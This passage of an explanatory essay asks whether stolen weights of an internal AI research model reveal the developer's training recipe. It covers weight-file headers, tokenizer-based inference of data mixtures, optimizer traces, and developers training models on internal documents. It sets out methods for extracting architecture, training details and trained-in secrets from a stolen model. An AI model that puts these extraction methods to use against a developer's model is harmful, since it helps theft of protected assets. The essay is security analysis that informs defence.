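# Whether stolen internal research models carry their developer's research recipes

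## What would stealing an internal research model give a thief?

An internal research model is an AI model that a developer uses for its own AI research and has trained on its own research code, design documents and records of experiments. Anyone who copies the model's file has the model. It is less clear whether the copy also carries the developer's knowledge of how to train models, and people who write about AI security disagree. The answer affects how heavily a developer should guard the file and how to read forecasts such as the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), in which a rival state steals the weights of a research model.

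### Weights, training and recipes

Weights are the numbers a model uses to turn an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them, arranged in tables called tensors, and running the model mostly means multiplying the input by one table after another. Training on very large amounts of text produces these numbers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, counts them among the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work, because someone who has them can run and alter the model without the developer's permission.

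Training starts from random numbers. The developer feeds in text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program then nudges each weight in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. In its simplest form the rule for one weight w is

w ← w − η·g

where g is the slope of the error with respect to that weight on the current batch of text, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the nudge. After T steps the finished weight is

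w_T = w_0 − (η₁g₁ + η₂g₂ + … + η_T·g_T)

The stolen file contains only the final weights, w_T, which are the sum of the starting weights and every update made during training. Many different sequences of updates could produce the same sum, so a thief can't simply read off the order of the training text or the learning rate used at each step. Real training programs use more complicated update rules than the one above. The file contains no log of the run, though the weights may retain traces of its history.

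Developers train models in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages for an unusually open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data, code and training logs along with the weights. Pretraining, the longest stage, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens from sources such as web pages, academic papers and code. A "midtraining" stage followed, with 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question-answering, and then a shorter stage on long documents. These stages produced a base model, the starting point for further training. To make the version that reasons step by step, the team first fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen body of data. They used worked examples, then pairs of better and worse answers. They finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems,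 a program scores the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Ettinger and colleagues use "recipe" for the data and method of each training stage. Here the word has a somewhat wider meaning, covering all the know-how that goes into training a model, including the choice of data, the architecture, the settings, the order of the stages, and what the developer tried and gave up on. Some of this know-how looks arbitrary to outsiders. The Olmo team set the peak learning rate at 3 × 10⁻⁴ for its model with 7 billion weights and at twice that for the one with 32 billion. The team found this unintuitive, though the larger model also trained on larger batches of text, which partly compensates for the higher rate. The team had little theory to guide it in later stages. It chose the learning rate for one round of fine-tuning by training with four candidate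 values in parallel, each on 256 processors for 36 hours, and comparing the results.

Suppose a developer's internal notes contain this entry: "When switching to the maths-heavy mix, keep 12% of the old web text in it and restart the learning rate at a third of its peak. With 5% the model got worse at ordinary prose. With 25% we lost half the gain in maths. Don't judge any mix before 40 billion tokens, they all look bad until then." A competitor with a similar project could use this entry within the week. But of the numbers in it, only the 12% might leave a faint statistical mark on the model the developer finally trained on that mix. The warnings about 5% and 25% concern other models, which the developer has probably deleted.

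Learning which methods fail is expensive. The main 32-billion-weight reasoning model in the Olmo family took about 56 days to train on 1,024 processors, which Ettinger and colleagues estimate cost $2.75 million. They note that this is the cost of applying their best recipe. The figure excludes their earlier work developing the recipe on smaller models.

### What could leave with the file

Someone who steals a model's weights might get a working model, its architecture, its training data, and the know-how to build the next one. These are easy to confuse because "stealing the model" covers all of them in ordinary speech.

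A thief is sure to get a working model. With enough hardware, the thief can run it, fine-tune it for new purposes and strip out its safety training. If the model is good at AI research, it can also serve as a good research assistant, whether or not it contains any information about its developer's methods.

A network's architecture is its layout, meaning how many layers it has, how wide they are, and how they connect. Much of this is visible in a weight file. The forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* points out that even a bare file gives the sizes of the tensors and often their names. It adds that a real thief would probably take some of the code as well, which would make the layout fairly easy to work out.

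Open-weight models offer a large natural experiment on whether a thief would also get the training data and know-how, since anyone who downloads one is in roughly the position of a thief who got only the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most models called "open source" are actually open-weight, because their developers withhold the training code and datasets. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with code for running them but not for training them. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, classifies 27 of 41 releases from 17 model families as open-weight. Only 14 came with substantial access to the training code and to data, or to information that would support reproduction.

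Researchers distinguish a model's weights from its training recipe and work to rebuild the recipe even when they have the weights, which suggests that weights don't reveal it easily. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, along with a technical paper, outsiders could run the model at once. About a week later, Hugging Face's *Open-R1* project set out to rebuild the training pipeline and the synthetic data, which it called "the missing pieces". *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on training a small model cheaply, lists what an "open-recipe" release must contain beyond the weights: the training data or a way to reconstruct it, the code for training and evaluation, detailed configurations, and intermediate artefacts from the run.

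People who have a model's weights may still not know what data it was trained on, and this can undermine their own work. Much academic research on reinforcement learning starts from open-weight models whose pretraining and midtraining data are secret. Ettinger and colleagues warn that those data may include the test questions that researchers later use to measure improvement, and that when this happens, rewarding the model on a spurious basis can seem to work as well as rewarding it for correct answers. Researchers cannot look up whether the model has seen the test questions, even though they have all of its weights.

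*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) points out that someone who has only the weights of an openly released model cannot reconstruct the model, or even verify that a stated training procedure produced those weights. This applies at least as much to stolen models, so a thief who did obtain what looked like the recipe would have no simple way to check it against the weights.

All this evidence comes from models built for general use, and there is no particular reason to think that their developers put internal research notes into the training data. An internal research model's training data, however, may include the experiment log, the configuration files and the argument in the team's chat about the 12%. Recovering that data would mean recovering the recipe, or much of it. The experience with open-weight models therefore shows that weights do not disclose a recipe merely because they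 were produced by it, but it is not evidence about models that were also trained on the recipe.

### RAND's definition of algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, is the fullest treatment of know-how as something to steal. It defines algorithmic insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that make AI systems materially better in some way developers care about, such as efficiency, capability or ease of deployment. A recipe, in the sense used above, combines many such insights with the settings that make them work.

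The report sorts insights into three categories by where they enter a model's life:

- Pretraining and training-time insights cover architecture, training algorithms, ways of gathering and cleaning data at scale, and scaling laws, which are measured relations between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power.
- Post-training insights are techniques for improving a base model at low cost, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's judgements of the model's answers supply the score.
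- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper, faster or more capable in use. They range from storing the weights at lower precision to the software scaffolding that lets a model call tools and work through long tasks.

Stealing the weights exposes some of these categories more than others. A new architectural feature has to be present in the weight file in some form, or the model would not run. A cleverly filtered dataset shapes the weights but is not written in the file. Scaffolding is ordinary software outside the model, so a thief who took only the weights would have to recreate it, unless the model had seen the code in training.

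Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude model weights and raw datasets from their definition of insights. They separate weights from insights because the two need different protection. Weights are a discrete object that a developer can keep on a few guarded servers, while insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. They also consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model. But the report still lists model weights among the places where an insight may "live", along with source code, design documents and experts' tacit knowledge. A footnote adds that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations used to make or improve them, but doesn't specify how many or which ones.

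The same report warns that a model may pick up insights from the material it is given. One of the 44 routes of attack it lists is leakage through coding assistants. An assistant trained on a company's whole codebase, or given search access to it, may suggest one team's sensitive method to an employee on another team who has no right to see it. The report recommends reviewing any use of sensitive insights as training data and confining the resulting models to the security boundary within which the insights already circulate.

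That safeguard works against people who can only send queries from outside. A thief who has the model can query it indefinitely without being monitored. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require developers to protect the weights first and then add protection for insights, but their framework lets developers choose a different level of security for each, on the assumption that they are different assets. If an internal research model has absorbed the insights, its weight file belongs to both classes of asset.

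### Banerjee's argument and the objection to it

Dave Banerjee's short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* puts the sceptical view most directly. It goes through the motives an attacker might have and concludes that insight into AI research is a poor one, since stealing weights "reveals the model architecture but not much else". Banerjee calls the post hastily written and offers little argument for the claim, but experience with open-weight models supports it fairly well.

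He makes two exceptions. One is a model that uses online learning, so its weights keep changing while people use it. If researchers discuss experiments with such a model, their conversations become training data. The other is a model that the developer has trained on internal documents, so trade secrets are "baked into the weights". In either case, Banerjee thinks the attacker could extract the secrets by prompting the stolen model. A footnote mentions model inversion, a family of attacks that infer training data from a model, as another way to learn how the developer built it.

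*Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (2025), a paper by Google researchers, describes the same danger at a trading company whose teams keep their algorithms secret from one another. The company trains a code-completion model on all of its code so that the completions can use its internal libraries. Without safeguards, any employee might then prompt the model into reproducing code he has no permission to read. Banerjee's exception is the same case with an AI developer in place of the trading company and a thief in place of the employee. The example is hypothetical, though, and it concerns reproducing code, which is narrower than recovering a research programme.

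Banerjee also remarks that an attacker good enough to take the weights has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets already, which would make a recipe inside the weights redundant. This seems right for an intruder with broad access to the developer's network, but less convincing for one who gets only a single file out. It is less convincing still if the developer has followed RAND's advice and divided its research into compartments so that no employee can see all of it, because a model trained on every compartment combines that research in its weights.

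A commenter on Banerjee's post was not persuaded by the exception. The commenter wrote that current frontier models do not reveal the insights behind their training to users, and "I doubt it's in their training data". Even someone with the model from before post-training, the commenter thought, might be unable to extract those insights by prompting. The commenter was, if anything, more hopeful about architecture and about working out some of the training data.

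The objection that the knowledge is not in the weights and the objection that a prompt would not bring it out need separate answers. That public models do not disclose their recipes is weak evidence for either. A model might not disclose its recipe because the recipe was never in its training data, because the model learned it too weakly to recall, or because the developer trained the model to decline such questions. A user of a public chatbot cannot tell these cases apart. Public chatbots are also the wrong test of Banerjee's exception, which applies only to models trained on internal documents, and the commenter may be right that today's public models were not.

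To establish the exception, Banerjee's side would need to show that developers train research models on their own material, and that this training leaves specific, usable detail in the weights that someone without the original documents can extract. Showing that a model can recite a famous poem would not be enough, because a poem appears in the training data many times and an experiment log perhaps once. The commenter's side could win by showing that developers keep their own material out of training and supply it only when the model is used, through search or in the prompt, so that it never reaches the weights. Otherwise, the commenter's side would have to show that a thief could not extract the knowledge even by fine-tuning the model and inspecting its internal workings, which is much harder to establish than the failure of a few prompts.

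Extracting a recipe also would not settle what the theft is worth. Take the invented note about the maths-heavy mix. The weights contain it only if the developer trained the model on the note itself, or on enough experiment records to imply it. The thief then needs a prompt or further training that gets the model to answer rather than refuse or offer a platitude. If the answer is "12%", the thief needs some way to tell it from a plausible 15%, because language models produce fluent invented figures as readily as remembered ones. The thief must also be able to use the figure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, so the right percentage would be of little use to a thief with no mathematics corpus and no large cluster.

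## What do the weight files show about architecture and training?

Someone with a stolen weight file can learn a good deal from it before running the model. Safetensors, a common format for sharing weights, starts with a header that gives the name, shape and number format of every tensor in the file. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* includes a few lines of code that fetch this header without downloading the weights. One entry in the header of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, is named "h.10.ln_1.weight" and has a length of 768. Anyone who works with these models would read that as a normalisation step in the layer numbered 10 of a network 768 numbers wide.

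Some weight file formats hold more information than others. GGUF, from the open-source ggml project, stores in one file everything a program needs to load a model, including the number of layers and attention heads, the longest input the model can take, and the whole vocabulary. The specification also has optional fields for the model's parent and for links to its training datasets, though a developer trying to keep its methods secret would presumably leave those blank.

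### Counting the weights

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In the simplest Llama models the attention block has four square matrices and the feed-forward block has three oblong ones. Suppose a header shows 32 layers, a width of 4,096, a feed-forward width of 11,008 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The thief can then count the weights:

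- attention, per layer: 4 × 4,096² = 67,108,864
- feed-forward, per layer: 3 × 4,096 × 11,008 = 135,266,304
- all 32 layers: 32 × 202,375,168 = 6,476,005,376
- input and output embeddings: 2 × 32,000 × 4,096 = 262,144,000
- total: 6,738,149,376

That is about 6.7 billion, which matches Meta's Llama 2 7B. The normalisation layers, which this count leaves out, add only 266,240 more.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one larger block, and a small matrix called a router picks a few experts for each token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models of this kind. The larger has 36 layers with 128 experts in each, and 114.71 billion of its 116.83 billion weights are in the expert blocks. Dividing by 36 and then by 128 gives about 24.9 million weights per expert, which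 matches the size of three 2,880 by 2,880 matrices, where 2,880 is the width of the model.

So the size of an expert is easy to recover, but the number of experts the model uses for each token is not. The router has 128 outputs whether it picks two experts or eight. The model card gives the number as four, and GGUF has a separate field for it because the shapes can't supply it. Other features of the same model divide in a similar way:

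| Feature of gpt-oss-120b | Value | Visible in the bare tensors? |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 36 | Yes, from the numbered names |
| Width | 2,880 | Yes, from the shapes |
| Vocabulary | 201,088 tokens | Yes, from the embedding table |
| Attention heads | 64 | Yes, because each head has its own learned bias |
| Number format of the experts | 4.25 bits per weight | Yes |
| Experts in use for each token | 4 | No |
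| Attention window in alternate layers | 128 tokens | No |
| Method of extending the context to 131,072 tokens | YaRN, a published technique | No |

The head count is visible here partly by luck. In the Llama example, a query matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 fits 32 heads of size 128 and 64 heads of size 64 equally well. A thief would also see that the experts use a number format of about four bits, but not that OpenAI did post-training with the weights already in that format, which is the part another developer might want to copy.

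### Running the model without its code

A configuration file would settle most of these questions. In *My Workflow for Understanding LLM Architectures*, Raschka (2026) explains that he draws his diagrams of new open-weight models from configuration files and reference code, because technical reports from industry labs have become less detailed. *From Scratch to Scale*, PyCon DE's summary of a keynote on this kind of reverse engineering, describes the further step of rebuilding the model layer by layer and comparing its output with that of a working implementation. A thief with only the weights would have no such implementation, and would have to guess the missing settings, run the model on ordinary text and see whether its predictions were any good.

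One contributor to *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* estimated that getting the weights to work would take anywhere between "many person-months and millions of person-years", depending on how many novelties the architecture contained. The contributor noted that getting Google's Gemma to work properly took a fair amount of effort, even with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation to start from. Another contributor thought one of the unknowns, the activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each feed-forward block), would be easier to work out. If the model used a standard function throughout, a thief could try each standard option and keep whichever did best on benchmarks.

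These are guesses by forum users. The top of the range seems far too high for a mostly conventional model, since each missing setting has only a handful of likely values. That reasoning would not apply to a really new kind of layer, because the shapes of its weights might give no hint of what to try.

The estimates matter less because a thief would probably take some of the code too, as someone replied on the forum. A server that runs a model needs both the weights and the code to run them, so an intruder who has reached the weights is close to the code. That code would fill the gaps in the table above, but it need not include the data mix, the learning rates or the scoring programs, which the developer uses only in training.

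### The tokenizer and rare tokens

A model also needs its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Most developers build one by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text into a new token, until the vocabulary is large enough. The ordered list of merges therefore shows what was common in the sample.

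Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, worked out how to turn that record into percentages. Let αᵢ be the unknown share of category i in the sample (French, say, or Python code), and let cᵢ(p, t) be how often the pair p occurs in text of that category once the first t − 1 merges are in place. If the tokenizer's next merge was the pair m, then m must have been at least as common in the whole mix as any other pair p:

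Σ αᵢ·cᵢ(m, t) ≥ Σ αᵢ·cᵢ(p, t)

Thousands of merges give a huge number of these inequalities, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the shares that violate them least. Hayase and colleagues tested this on tokenizers they had built from known mixes. With ten languages, the typical error was around 0.015 of a percentage point. Kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, were harder to tell apart, and the error was more than one percentage point.

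For commercial tokenizers, the method estimated that the tokenizer's training data was 63% code for GPT-3.5, 39% non-English text for GPT-4o, and 57.5% code for an early version of Anthropic's Claude tokenizer. Hayase and colleagues also noticed that Llama 3's merge list consists of GPT-3.5's 100,000 merges followed by 27,744 new ones, and this kind of borrowing is obvious from a weight file.

These percentages describe the text used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the data for the first Llama model. Hayase and colleagues estimated 23.1% for its tokenizer, and they suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mix. Developers also reuse tokenizers (GPT-4 uses GPT-3.5's), so the merge list may reflect a choice made for an earlier model. The list is often public, because developers publish tokenizers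 for closed models to let customers estimate their bills. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a model can run without the merge list, so a developer who wanted to hide it could leave it out. The remaining vocabulary contains less information and is harder to attack.

A model's vocabulary still reveals some information about its training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the longer Chinese tokens in the vocabulary that GPT-4o shares with several later OpenAI models in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. They labelled 773 as pollution, mostly phrases from gambling and pornographic websites. Byte-pair encoding tends to add common strings first, so a token's position in the vocabulary roughly indicates its frequency. Zhang and colleagues fitted this relation on open datasets and estimated that pages related to one adult film performer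 made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese pretraining data. They could not check the figure against OpenAI's actual data.

Someone with the weights can also look for unusual tokens that appeared in training. Each token has its own vector in the embedding table, and the vector of a token that never appeared in training tends to differ from the others, often by being much shorter. After OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, outsiders used vector lengths to pick out unusual tokens, then asked the models to translate them. The models correctly translated some of the phrases from adult websites, so those phrases were probably in the training data, though perhaps only in lists of terms for blocking software.

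A spy would learn little from junk tokens in the vocabulary. They show that some junk got past the filters, but not what the filters were. An internal research model might have slightly more revealing tokens if its developer built a new tokenizer partly from its own code, because a very common internal name could then become a token. But byte-pair encoding keeps frequent fragments of words, so the vocabulary would never include a sentence about how much old web text to put in the training mix.

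### Traces of the training run

The weights themselves carry some marks of how the developer trained them. The clearest are from the optimizer, the program that turns gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW is the usual choice, and Muon is a newer rival that some frontier developers have adopted. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained GPT-2 with each and compared the stable rank of the resulting matrices, which is

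(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²) / σ₁²

Here the σ's are the matrix's singular values, ordered from largest to smallest. They measure how much the matrix stretches its input in different directions. A high stable rank means the matrix spreads its effect over many directions. The average stable rank was 65.75 with AdamW and 114.72 with Muon. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) also reports that singular values differ visibly between the two optimizers in a Llama model with half a billion weights.

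A thief could probably use the stable rank of the weights to tell which optimizer the developer had used, given models of the same kind trained with each optimizer for comparison. In small experiments, *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) found that stable rank collapsed under AdamW on language but not on images, and did not collapse under Muon on either.

Knowing the optimizer would have some practical value, because Liu and colleagues found that a model forgets less during fine-tuning if the optimizer is the same as in pretraining. The thief might also use this finding as a cruder test of which optimizer was used, by fine-tuning the model with both optimizers and seeing which causes less forgetting.

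The learning rate is harder to recover. Most developers add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so the simple update rule becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ)·w − η·g

where λ is the strength of the decay. Now take the input embedding of a token that never occurs in the training text. Its gradient g is zero throughout, so it does nothing but shrink, and its length at the end of the run is

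|w_T| = |w₀|·(1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ)…(1 − η_Tλ) ≈ |w₀|·e^(−λ(η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T))

If the thief can guess the starting length, this calculation gives λ times the sum of all the learning rates. That constrains the learning-rate schedule but doesn't identify it, because many schedules have the same sum. The calculation fails if the developer exempted embeddings from weight decay or used a single table for input and output, both of which are common.

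Weights that receive gradients retain little information about the early part of the run. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) tracked the attention matrices of a 1.2-billion-weight model and found that their overall size rose while the learning rate warmed up and fell as it decayed. *OPEN-1B* (2026), an account of a training run with unusually complete logs, reports that some attention matrices stopped growing after 120 to 180 billion tokens. From then on, weight decay roughly balanced the gradients, and the learning rate and decay strength determined how fast the matrices changed. The final size of such a matrix depends mostly on the last part of the schedule. The training program in the *OPEN-1B* run also skipped 10 of 80,957 steps because the gradient was too large. These skips appear only in the logs, since a skipped step changes no weights.

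Some methods remove even the trace that the learning rate leaves in the sizes of the matrices. The optimizer in *Puro-2B* rescales many of the matrices to their starting size after every step, so their size after rescaling can't reflect the learning rate, though it might well reveal the method.

Researchers have tried to automate this kind of inference by training one network to predict facts about others from their weights. *The Reference Matters* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on image models, predicting which classes of image had been used to fine-tune each one. The best method was right between 79% and 97% of the time, depending on the architecture, compared with 51% to 66% for a baseline using simple statistics of the weights. The method requires a family of models that all started from the same weights, so that subtracting what they share leaves the change that fine-tuning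 made. This suggests that a thief would learn more from two checkpoints of the same model than from one. But to train the predictor, the thief would also need many of the developer's models and records of how each was trained, and a thief with those records would have little need for a predictor.

Attempts to infer the training data from the weights, including *WARP* (2026), which estimates data mixtures, have so far dealt with small models like GPT-2. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) assumes the attacker already has the weights from before fine-tuning and knows the optimizer and the number of steps, so its method requires part of the recipe as input.

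A thief might also hand the file to an AI system and ask how the developer trained the model, but a correct answer could be a guess. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that a language model may correctly guess another model's training data from its own knowledge of public datasets, without having understood the weights. Training settings can be guessed too, since "AdamW with a few hundred steps of warm-up" is a decent guess for many models, even for someone who hasn't seen their weights.

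### What open-weight releases suggest about the rest

Puro-2B's developers released ten versions of their model. All ten share an architecture, slightly altered from one that Alibaba had published, so their headers should look the same. The versions differ in how long the team trained them and in the recipe for the second phase of training. In the plainest recipe, the team shuffled the data and let the learning rate decay. A second recipe put the more highly rated text later, and matched what the plain recipe would have achieved with 1.65 times the budget. When the team also held the learning rate constant towards the end and averaged six checkpoints, the result matched the plain recipe with 2.4 times the budget. Someone with only the best version would have the better model, but its header would not reveal the data ordering or checkpoint averaging that produced it.

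Data filters are also hard to recover, because they work by leaving text out. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the pretraining data of gpt-oss. A user might notice gaps in what the model knows, but could not work out the filter's rules or thresholds from them. In reinforcement learning, the program that scores the model's attempts affects the weights only through the scores, and many different scoring programs would change the weights in much the same way. Failed experiments leave no trace in the weights because they were run on other models.

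A thief who took a checkpoint saved for resuming training would learn somewhat more. Such a checkpoint usually includes the optimizer's running averages and the step number, and often the current learning rate. *Puro-2B* lists the complete training state and the order of the samples among the things that open-weight releases generally withhold. With the training state, a thief could resume the run where it stopped, but would still need data to continue and would not know why the developer had chosen those settings.

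The gpt-oss model card describes the architecture in detail, most of which outsiders could have got from the released files, but gives much less detail about training. It describes the data only as text amounting to "trillions of tokens", with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. For reinforcement learning, it mentions techniques similar to those behind o3, one of OpenAI's commercial models at the time. If OpenAI had expected competitors to work out those techniques from the weights, it would have had a good reason not to release the weights, though it may have thought the techniques were no longer worth hiding.

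Leaked models have not been much more revealing. In January 2024 someone posted a model called Miqu in GGUF format, which people could run straight away. It had the layout of Meta's Llama 2 70B. The explanation of its origin came from Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, who said his company had retrained it from Llama 2.

Many capable people have had public weights to study for years. If there were a practical way to reconstruct a training run from the weights it produced, the distinction between open-weight and open-recipe models would probably have disappeared by now.

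An internal research model's file would be no easier to read in this way. Training a model on the developer's notes changes the values of its weights but not the header. The invented note about keeping 12% of the old web text would add no tensor or configuration field, and no known statistic of the weights would reveal it. Someone inspecting the file probably couldn't even tell whether the developer had trained the model on internal documents.

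The recipe may still be recoverable from a model trained on documents that describe it, because the recipe was then a subject in the training data, like chemistry or French. People get chemistry out of a model by asking it questions, not by analyzing the singular values of its weights. Open-weight models must already contain some recipes in this sense, since their training data often include academic papers, some of which describe how to train models.

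A model can only be trained on documents that already exist. An internal research model could therefore have been trained on the records of its predecessors and the plans for its own training, but not on the log of its own final stages, unless the developer trained it further afterwards. A thief who had only the weights would have little evidence about those stages beyond the sizes and singular values of the matrices.

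## How does a lab's own research get into a model's weights?

A developer could give a model the invented note about keeping 12% of the old web text in several ways. It could add the note to a large body of text for continued pretraining, which trains the model further to predict the next token in new documents. It could turn the note into worked examples for fine-tuning, or set reinforcement-learning tasks that are easier for a model that knows the note. An employee could also paste the note into a prompt. Any of these might help the model with its work, but what someone would get by copying the weights afterwards would differ greatly between them.

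### Routes into the weights

Continued pretraining trains a model on more text than the other methods do. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra et al., 2026) describes how Google used a closely related method to make Gemini for Google, an internal version of its Gemini models. The team assembled about a trillion tokens from the company's engineering records. These included finished code, design documents, an internal question-and-answer site, reviewers' comments with the edits that resolved them, failed builds with their fixes, and timelines of what engineers had searched for and read. Documentation and questions make up 5% of a sample mix given only for illustration, which in a trillion tokens would be 50 billion tokens of engineers explaining things to each other.

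The team did not train on all of this in the same way. With documents and logs, it used ordinary next-token prediction. With code edits, the team showed the model the old code and an instruction, such as a reviewer's comment, and counted its errors only on the edit. Training then reduces the quantity

L = −Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed only over the tokens of the edit

Suppose the note about the 12% went into the training data as an instruction, and the resulting change to a configuration file went in as the edit. Training would make the model more likely to write 12% in similar files, but it wouldn't directly train the model to reproduce the warnings about 5% and 25%. If the same note went in as a plain document, the model would be trained to predict the warnings too. So even a full list of the training data would not be enough to determine what the model had learned to reproduce.

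Training on internal material at this scale can damage a model. When the team started from the finished Gemini model, its score fell from 16.6% to 1.3% on competitive programming problems and from 45.8% to 11.9% on data science problems. The team recovered most of the loss by starting from an earlier checkpoint and mixing in some of the original pretraining data, which brought the scores to 12.0% and 39.0%. A developer probably wouldn't do this for a few thousand research notes alone, but it might well add them to a mix it was already preparing.

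Fine-tuning uses much less text, which people usually choose with more care. The fine-tuning data for Gemini for Google included logs of employees asking for code changes, with their verdicts on the results, and good answers from internal chatbots. A developer could also fine-tune a model on research records, training it to predict from the state of an experiment what the researcher did next. The model would learn to take similar steps, along with any facts those steps contain.

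Such records usually leave out the researcher's reasoning, and a developer may be tempted to fill it in. Kini and colleagues did this for old code changes by generating a series of searches and reasoning steps that could plausibly have led to each one. A model trained on research records completed this way might give a thief a detailed but false reason for a decision. Checking whether the model recalls its training data correctly would not catch the error, because the false reason would be in that data.

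Text in the prompt doesn't change the weights. The model uses it only during the session, so a thief who took only the weights would get none of it. Kini and colleagues note that many companies use a search system to find relevant documents and add them to the prompt. This method seems well suited to research notes, which go out of date quickly, because adding a document to a search index is much faster than retraining a large model.

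The contents of a prompt can still reach the weights later if the developer trains on transcripts of the model's work. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the developer retrains its research model every day on data that the previous day's version produced. A transcript of an AI agent doing research contains the documents it read and the results of its experiments, which may be new to the model, though the model's own words would add little that it did not already know. If the developer trains on the whole transcript, a note that someone pasted into a prompt on Monday could be in the weights on Tuesday. If the developer counts errors only on the model's own words, the model would learn the conclusions it wrote down and only those parts of the note that it had repeated. Developers' publications do not make clear whether any of them retrains a research model this often.

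### What developers have disclosed

Google has trained models on its own material for some years and has published the most about doing so. Langley (2024), in *Google quietly launches internal AI model named 'Goose' to help employees write*, reported on internal documents about a staff-only descendant of Gemini trained on 25 years of the company's engineering expertise. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) describes another version of Gemini that a Google team fine-tuned on internal code and data and used to update old code. Gemini for Google is the largest effort of this kind with a detailed public account. Its developers compared it with ordinary Gemini in a trial with 29,000 employees, so it was a working tool and not just an experiment.

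Press reports suggest that Google now relies more heavily on such models. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* cites unnamed sources who say the company cannot release models trained on its internal code because that code looks so different from public code. heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* instead attributes this to the trade secrets the models contain. If heise is right, Google already treats these weights as carrying secrets, which is close to the exception Banerjee made for models trained on internal documents. But both accounts are second-hand, and the secrets could be about any part of Google's business.

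Kini and colleagues do not say whether their trillion tokens of training data included code or records from Google's AI research. Some may have been included, because Google develops its software in one very large repository. The company might equally have excluded its most sensitive work on model training.

Google may also have trained its public models on internal data. The European Union requires developers to summarise their training data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, has a category for data from the company's business operations or "directly from its workforce". This could include anything from research documents to employees' ratings of chatbot answers.

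Other developers have announced plans or started collecting data. The Information reports that Microsoft's leaders think they can build coding models from the proprietary code of roughly 100,000 software engineers. A Meta vice president asked engineers across the company to make at least one code change a week to help improve its models, according to Mann's *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI*. In April 2026, Meta also began recording US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and taking occasional screenshots, according to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026). The recordings were meant to teach AI agents to use computers, but a screenshot of a researcher's screen would also show the researcher's work. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026) reports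 that Meta paused the programme in June, after employees' data became visible across the company.

Elon Musk has made the broadest public claim about training on a company's internal data. Tech Brew reports that he told SpaceX staff the Grok model would train on "the sum total of all SpaceX information", including data from employees, but did not explain how. Taken literally, this would include any AI research the company does, but a remark at a staff meeting doesn't establish what is in the training data.

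Much less is public about OpenAI and Anthropic. A California law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but PYMNTS found that the two companies' first filings name no specific datasets or repositories. They list broad categories such as public information, user data and "human-generated training data". The law also exempts systems that a company uses only internally, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert's *AI Legal Updates* (2026), so even a detailed filing might have left out internal research models.

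These disclosures show that at least one leading developer has trained large models on its own code, design documents and records of engineers' work. They do not show that any developer has trained a model on its experiment logs, data-mixing results or plans for training the next model, and whether a stolen model carries its developer's research recipe depends on that.

Some developers plausibly train models on their own research records. They already have the records, nobody else does, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin has told staff that better coding models are a step towards AI that can improve itself. But a developer worried about leaks has good reason to keep the records in a search system, where it can control who sees each document.

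### How much the weights can hold

A model with enough room for a developer's research notes might still fail to keep them, but a model without enough room could not keep them at all. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much small language models can store. They trained on random tokens, so that the models had no patterns to learn and could only memorise. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits of information. After training, they calculated how many bits someone would need to write down the same sequences with the model's help:

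memorised bits = 704·N + Σ log₂ P(x)

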